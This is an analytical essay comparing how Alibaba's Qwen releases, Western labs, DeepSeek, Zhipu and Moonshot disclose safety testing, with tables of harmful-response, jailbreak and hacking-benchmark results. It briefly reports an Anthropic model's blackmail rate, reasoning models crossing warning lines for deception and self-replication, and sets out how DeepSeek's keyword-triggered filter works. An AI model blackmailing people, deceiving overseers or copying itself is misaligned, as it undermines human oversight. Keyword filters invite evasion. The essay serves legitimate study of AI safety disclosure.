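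Alibaba had a full year to learn from gpt-oss, which already sets a usable standard for open weights, though Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer (August 2026) is closer in date to Qwen3.8. Alibaba released Qwen3.8's weights in August 2026 with no published test of what the model could do after retraining. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the training data and methods as undisclosed, so outsiders can't use the data to estimate how much hazardous science the model was trained on.

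### Is a research report the wrong thing to compare?

Most readers of technical reports are engineers, so it would be unreasonable to criticize a paper on model architecture for not covering biological weapons.

This objection works well if Qwen3's report is compared only with Anthropic's system card. It doesn't work against the comparison with Meta, whose papers on Llama 2 and Llama 3 are research reports with long sections on safety. It would also be more persuasive if Alibaba published the missing material elsewhere, such as in the model cards or under the "Safety Evaluation Phase" heading on its governance page.

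In 2025, the Qwen team published Qwen3-4B's harmful-response rates in the separate Qwen3Guard paper, where readers could easily miss them. In a proposed edit titled *Improve model card*, nielsr, a Hugging Face employee, suggested adding the paper's abstract and clearer links to the card for Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, the experimental model with extra safety training. A system card collects a model's safety results in one place, so readers don't have to search for them. The lack of one matters less if readers can find the results elsewhere, but most Qwen models don't seem to have any public safety results.

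Length is a poor measure too. The contents list in Bai and colleagues' report goes up to page 58, and about 18 of those pages are an appendix on human evaluation, including sample answers. None of the headings concerns safety. Anthropic's 120-page system card includes a long discussion of whether Claude might have welfare of its own, which is of little use for judging whether the model could help a terrorist. The most useful safety passage in any general Qwen report takes up less than a page. Perhaps three more sentences, giving the number of prompts, the judge and a count of false refusals, would have made it much better.

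### Developers marking their own work

Every developer in the table chose its own tests and ran most of them itself. Touvron and colleagues judged all the models by Meta's own content rules, which they say probably favoured Llama 2. Yang and colleagues give no such warning when they write that Qwen2 performs better than GPT-4.

A system card can give a misleading impression of rigour. A developer can select tests its model will pass, run them on an older version or describe a weak result generously. It can also loosen its own safety requirements. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI did that, its system card could show that a model met every requirement even though the release was riskier.

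Published details limit how far a developer can skew its self-assessment. Outsiders can notice when a published threshold changes, and a named outside tester can object to a misleading summary. Anthropic would have found it awkward to suppress Apollo's advice on Opus 4 after inviting Apollo to test the model. Alibaba's few safety claims face no such check, so doubts about self-assessment apply more strongly to them than to the Western cards.

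Anthropic has published unfavourable findings about its own models, including the blackmail rate, the missing dataset and the failure to rule out help with biological weapons. This shows that companies can report unfavourable findings when they assess themselves, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic disclosed everything, and a reputation for candour has commercial value. Alibaba has also published unfavourable findings, including Qwen2's rate of 22.91% on pornography and Qwen3-4B's failures on jailbreak prompts, but none about dangerous capabilities.

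### Late and missing Western cards

Western companies have often failed to meet the standard that this comparison sets for Alibaba. In 2023, several of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies undertook to set thresholds for severe risks and to explain how they would respond to them. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI signed, but Alibaba didn't. These cases followed:

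| Developer and model | Release | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, deep research | 2 February 2025 | System card, 25 February | 23 days |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short model card, 16 April | 22 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | Not applicable |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card, 20 August | 42 days |

Google explained that the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental. But people could already use the model, so they needed just as much information about it. Alibaba did better with QwQ-32B-Preview, one of its own experimental releases, whose card included a safety warning from the start.

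OpenAI said GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get its own system card, TechCrunch reported that April. This has some logic, since a model weaker than one already tested may add little risk, but the developer decides what counts as a frontier model. The following month, OpenAI posted some harmful-response scores for GPT-4.1 on a web page, which is still more than Alibaba has published for any main Qwen release since Qwen2.

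Grok 4 is the closest parallel to Qwen. xAI launched it as one of the most capable models in the world without a safety document, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. For six weeks, outsiders knew as little about xAI's tests as they now know about Alibaba's tests of Qwen3.8. The card xAI later published included some results, so the lack of a document in July had been poor evidence that no tests existed. Alibaba may likewise have test results that it hasn't published.

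Stanford's 2025 transparency index also gave xAI 14 points out of 100, ranking it below Alibaba. Evidently, a company's country doesn't reliably predict how much it discloses.

Testing a model late is riskier when its weights are open, because the developer can't take back copies that others have downloaded. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the weights of a model called WizardLM-2, then withdrew them almost immediately because they had forgotten a test for toxic output that Microsoft required. Other people had already downloaded the model and soon put copies back online.

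All the late Western cards in the table came out within six weeks. Alibaba had apparently published no harmful-response rate or dangerous-capability result for Qwen3.8 by the time it launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, 96 days after releasing Qwen3.8's weights.

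## Do other Chinese developers disclose more?

Some do. DeepSeek has published far more detailed harmfulness results for its R1 model than Alibaba has for any main Qwen release. Zhipu published hacking scores for its GLM-5.3 model and held back the weights for two weeks because of what the model could do. Chinese norms therefore don't fully explain Alibaba's silence about Qwen3 and Qwen3.8. But neither DeepSeek's safety report nor Zhipu's model card includes a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

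### DeepSeek-R1 before and after peer review

DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 and a technical report in January 2025. *Nature* published a revised version of the report that September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review, and reports that the team added details about its training data and safety in response to reviewers' comments.

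The revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), has a long safety report as an appendix. Much of it can't have been in the January version, because the team took some results in April 2025 from HELM, a Stanford platform that runs the same tests on many models, and compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February.

The main test covers 28 kinds of harm, from discrimination to cybercrime. The team wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each kind and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions across both languages. GPT-4o classified each response as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and the team reports that its labels matched those of human judges more than 95% of the time on a sample. For a second test, the team combined the questions with jailbreak instructions drawn at random from a set of 2,232.

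| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Refused, plain questions | Unsafe, jailbreak prompts | Refused, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
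| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

The table includes the harmful-response rates that Alibaba left out of its own Qwen2.5 report. On plain questions, Qwen2.5 gave fewer unsafe answers than R1 or GPT-4o, by much more than the margin of error, which is about two points for Qwen2.5 (somewhat more in practice, because each question appears in two languages). Alibaba would have benefited from publishing a table like this, so embarrassment is not a very convincing explanation for the omission. Embarrassment could still explain the omission for Qwen3, which was trained differently.

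The filter in the second row runs only on DeepSeek's own service:

1. The system checks the user's message against a list of risky keywords.
2. If it finds one, it sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with a list of 11 safety standards.
3. DeepSeek-V3 looks for violations, and the system uses its verdict to decide whether to withdraw the exchange.

The team published all 11 standards, whereas the Qwen2 report doesn't include the principles behind that model's safety data. With the filter on, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to plain questions. The most likely reason is that the long jailbreak instructions contain more of the filter's keywords.

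People who download R1 don't get this filter, so the 85.9% figure applies to them. The team advises anyone who builds a service on R1 to add a similar one. Neither Qwen3.8 card includes this kind of advice.

Some of the team's conclusions about R1 are more favourable than its results support. Guo and colleagues call the unfiltered model moderately safe and comparable to GPT-4o, which is fair for plain questions but not for jailbreak prompts. They also write that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal behaviour. With the filter, 6.6% of its answers to these questions were unsafe, the lowest rate of the four broad categories, but without it the rate was 28.9%, the second highest. The team published both sets of figures, so readers can see the discrepancy.

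On the harmful requests in HarmBench, R1 by itself scored 35.0 for safety and Qwen2.5 scored 83.0. The team found that R1 did badly mainly on copyright, for example by writing out song lyrics on request, so the low score is little evidence of how it handles requests about weapons. Another test, with 9,330 questions in 50 languages, gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. A model that refused everything would score 80%, more than R1 by itself (74.2%) or GPT-4o (75.2%).

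The training section is also more specific than Qwen3's. The team trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and used it to score R1's reasoning as well as its answers.

The biggest omission is a test of dangerous capabilities. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that users can retrain the model to remove its protections. But they don't measure how much R1 would help an attacker. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* calls the *Nature* paper's safety evaluation very thorough but entirely static, whereas real attackers change their approach as they go. The evaluation's 2,232 jailbreak instructions only partly answer this criticism, because they were fixed in advance.

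DeepSeek's later report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), contains equally detailed counts for ordinary tasks. On 196 easy factual questions, one web search method beat another 110 times, lost 43 times and tied 43 times. These counts measure usefulness, so they don't show whether DeepSeek repeated its R1 safety tests on V4.

### Zhipu's GLM models

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, included a short safety section in *GLM-4.5* (2025). It gives results on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese on subjects such as illegal activities, mental health and privacy. GLM-4.5 scored 89.87, close to GPT-4.1 at 89.71 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, at 90.48.

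The team describes part of this result as success in preventing responses about illegal activities. A multiple-choice test can't show that, because a model might pick "report it to the bank" as the right reaction to a fraudulent email and still write a fraudulent email when asked. Qwen2's table was small, but it measured what the model wrote.

Zhipu's disclosures about GLM-5.3 are more unusual. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026, Zhipu warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Selected security partners got access first. Alibaba had released the weights of Qwen3.8 two days before the warning.

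The model card, *GLM-5.3*, has scores on three hacking benchmarks. One of them, CyberGym, tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in software, and Zhipu gives a score for each of its rivals:

| Model | CyberGym score |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 83.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 78.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1 |
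| GLM-5.2 | 77.2 |

Qwen3.8-Max does have a public cyber score, but it appears on the model card of a competitor, Zhipu. Zhipu doesn't say on the card who ran CyberGym on the rival models. If the score is right, Qwen3.8-Max is about as good at finding flaws as GLM-5.2, the model Zhipu released before GLM-5.3. The result gives little reason to think that Alibaba should have delayed Qwen3.8. It is also only one test, and finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it.

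GLM-5.3 improved most at the harder task, exploiting flaws. ExploitGym has 869 tasks that test this. With a two-hour limit, GLM-5.3 solved 105 and GLM-5.2 solved 29. The best model in the comparison solved 216. Zhipu writes that GLM-5.3's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

Both GLM models share a base model, so post-training produced the whole improvement. This matters for every open-weight developer, including Alibaba, because someone who retrains a downloaded model may be able to make it better at hacking as well as more obedient. Tests of the model as released would not show the added hacking ability.

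The card gives tasks, scores and a comparison with other models, but it falls short of a full dangerous-capability result because it sets no threshold and doesn't link the two-week delay to a particular score. It also has no harmful-response rates. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Zhipu added safeguards to reject malicious requests, but the card doesn't show how well they work.

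eWeek also quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, who said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay to open weights on safety grounds before. Wagner is well placed to know, though Concordia AI isn't a detached observer of Zhipu. The two organisations have since written a set of guidelines together.

Those guidelines, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), say that a necessary step before releasing an open-weight model is to retrain it for harmful uses and test what it can then do. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025. The GLM-5.3 card reports no such test, but it came out three months before the guidelines, so Zhipu's next open release will be a better check on whether the company follows its own advice.

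Tse and colleagues also write that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They propose an overall judgement of the model's abilities, who could misuse it, where people will run it and how well society could cope. That may be sensible, but a developer could justify almost any release that way.

### Moonshot's Kimi models

Moonshot's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 has a short section on red teaming. Moonshot used Promptfoo's software to generate harmful requests and several kinds of attack, then ran them on Kimi K2, two DeepSeek models and Qwen3-235B-A22B. As with Qwen2.5, a competitor tested a large Qwen model for harmfulness when Alibaba had published no harmfulness rate for it.

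The best-known safety evidence on Kimi K3 comes from governments. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint evaluation by the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The two institutes describe the weights as not yet released, so outsiders can evidently do useful work between a hosted launch and an open release, although they can't retrain the model yet. With Qwen3.8, that period lasted nine days.

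### Shanghai AI Laboratory's capability tests

The clearest Chinese example of published testing for dangerous capabilities comes from a research institution, Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which it published in July 2025, covers seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

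The laboratory sorts models into zones using yellow lines, which mark an early warning, and red lines, which mark unacceptable risk. It found that no recent model crossed a red line in any area, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication.

The laboratory's February 2026 update uses harder hacking scenarios and also tests ways to reduce the risks. It covers only five areas and leaves out collusion and biological and chemical risks, so the results for those two areas predate many of the models that people now download.

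A second Chinese group, led by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, published a set of frontier-risk tests in 2026, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues). Chinese researchers have the expertise to run such tests and the freedom to publish at least some of the results. The developers could use these methods or pay these groups to test a model before release.

### What surveys have found

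*New report on the state of AI safety in China* summarises an early survey of Chinese AI safety, which found that the evaluations Chinese laboratories had published by 2023 mostly covered truthfulness and toxic content, not dangerous capabilities. The first Qwen report fits this description, except that its tests didn't cover toxic content. GLM-5.3 shows that the description no longer holds for every company.

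Later surveys measure different things. Concordia AI's monitoring platform tests models from 15 developers around the world for hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, so it shows how the models behave rather than what their developers publish. In *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI complains that developers' own assessments aren't standardised and that nobody independently verifies them. Its headline finding in May 2026, in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August, Concordia AI was reporting that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

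The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) is closer to a survey of disclosure. An expert panel assesses eight companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud, and the institute sends each one a questionnaire with six questions on outside testing before release. The questionnaire can reveal tests that no technical report mentions, but only if the company replies.

### Why do Chinese developers publish so little?

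One possible explanation is that Chinese rules push developers to test for prohibited content but don't require them to publish the results. Documents support the first part of this explanation. The Chinese standard that CSET translated mainly covers services that can shape public opinion. DeepSeek's 11 standards include compliance with "local policies", and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classifier has a category for politically sensitive content. A company that has to pass tests on such content has a reason to build those tests first.

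DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba publish very different amounts, which suggests that they are probably not obeying a common, enforced duty to publish. China's national cybersecurity standards committee does recommend that open-source developers and communities strengthen their rules on disclosing risks, according to Tse and colleagues. DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports. DeepSeek released R1 the following month and published its detailed safety comparison later.

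State-linked testers can also be selective about what they report. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has a safety benchmark with topics such as "appeal for power". The benchmark's early 2025 update reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, according to the newsletter ChinAI. CAICT published its coding-model security results in full for the first time that November, according to AI Safety in China, and has since invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments.

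New rules might lead to more testing without much more public disclosure, because developers could give their results to officials and publish nothing. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Cheung and Wang argue that the government is moving towards security reviews for the most capable open models.

This explanation can't account for the differences between companies, because DeepSeek and Alibaba work under the same national rules. At most, it explains why Alibaba can publish so little without getting into trouble.

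Peer review is the best-documented explanation for disclosure, although the evidence is a single case. Scientific American reports that the team added material on safety in response to reviewers' comments, and the April 2025 results show that the team was still gathering evidence months after the release. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said that it is very hard to judge whether these systems pose risks unless sharing such information is the norm.

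Peer review also has limits. It did not lead DeepSeek to publish a dangerous-capability result, and the *Nature* paper appeared 240 days after DeepSeek released the weights, too late to affect the release decision. Journal review of the Qwen3 report might have produced a better version of Qwen2's safety table, but this is conjecture.

The remaining explanation is that open-weight developers compete on benchmark scores, so they publish what makes their models look capable. The documents are consistent with this, as the GLM-5.3 card has 16 benchmarks and the Qwen3.8 card has 31, but neither includes a harmful-response rate. The explanation is still conjecture, since no developer has given competition as the reason.

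Competition can also encourage disclosure. Zhipu published its hacking scores partly because they were impressive, and defenders could use them to anticipate what was coming. Alibaba likewise used harmful-response rates to promote Qwen2 in 2024, when it announced that the model was safer than GPT-4. But competition is unlikely to lead a company to publish results that make its own model look bad. DeepSeek published such a result only in a paper it had sent to a journal.
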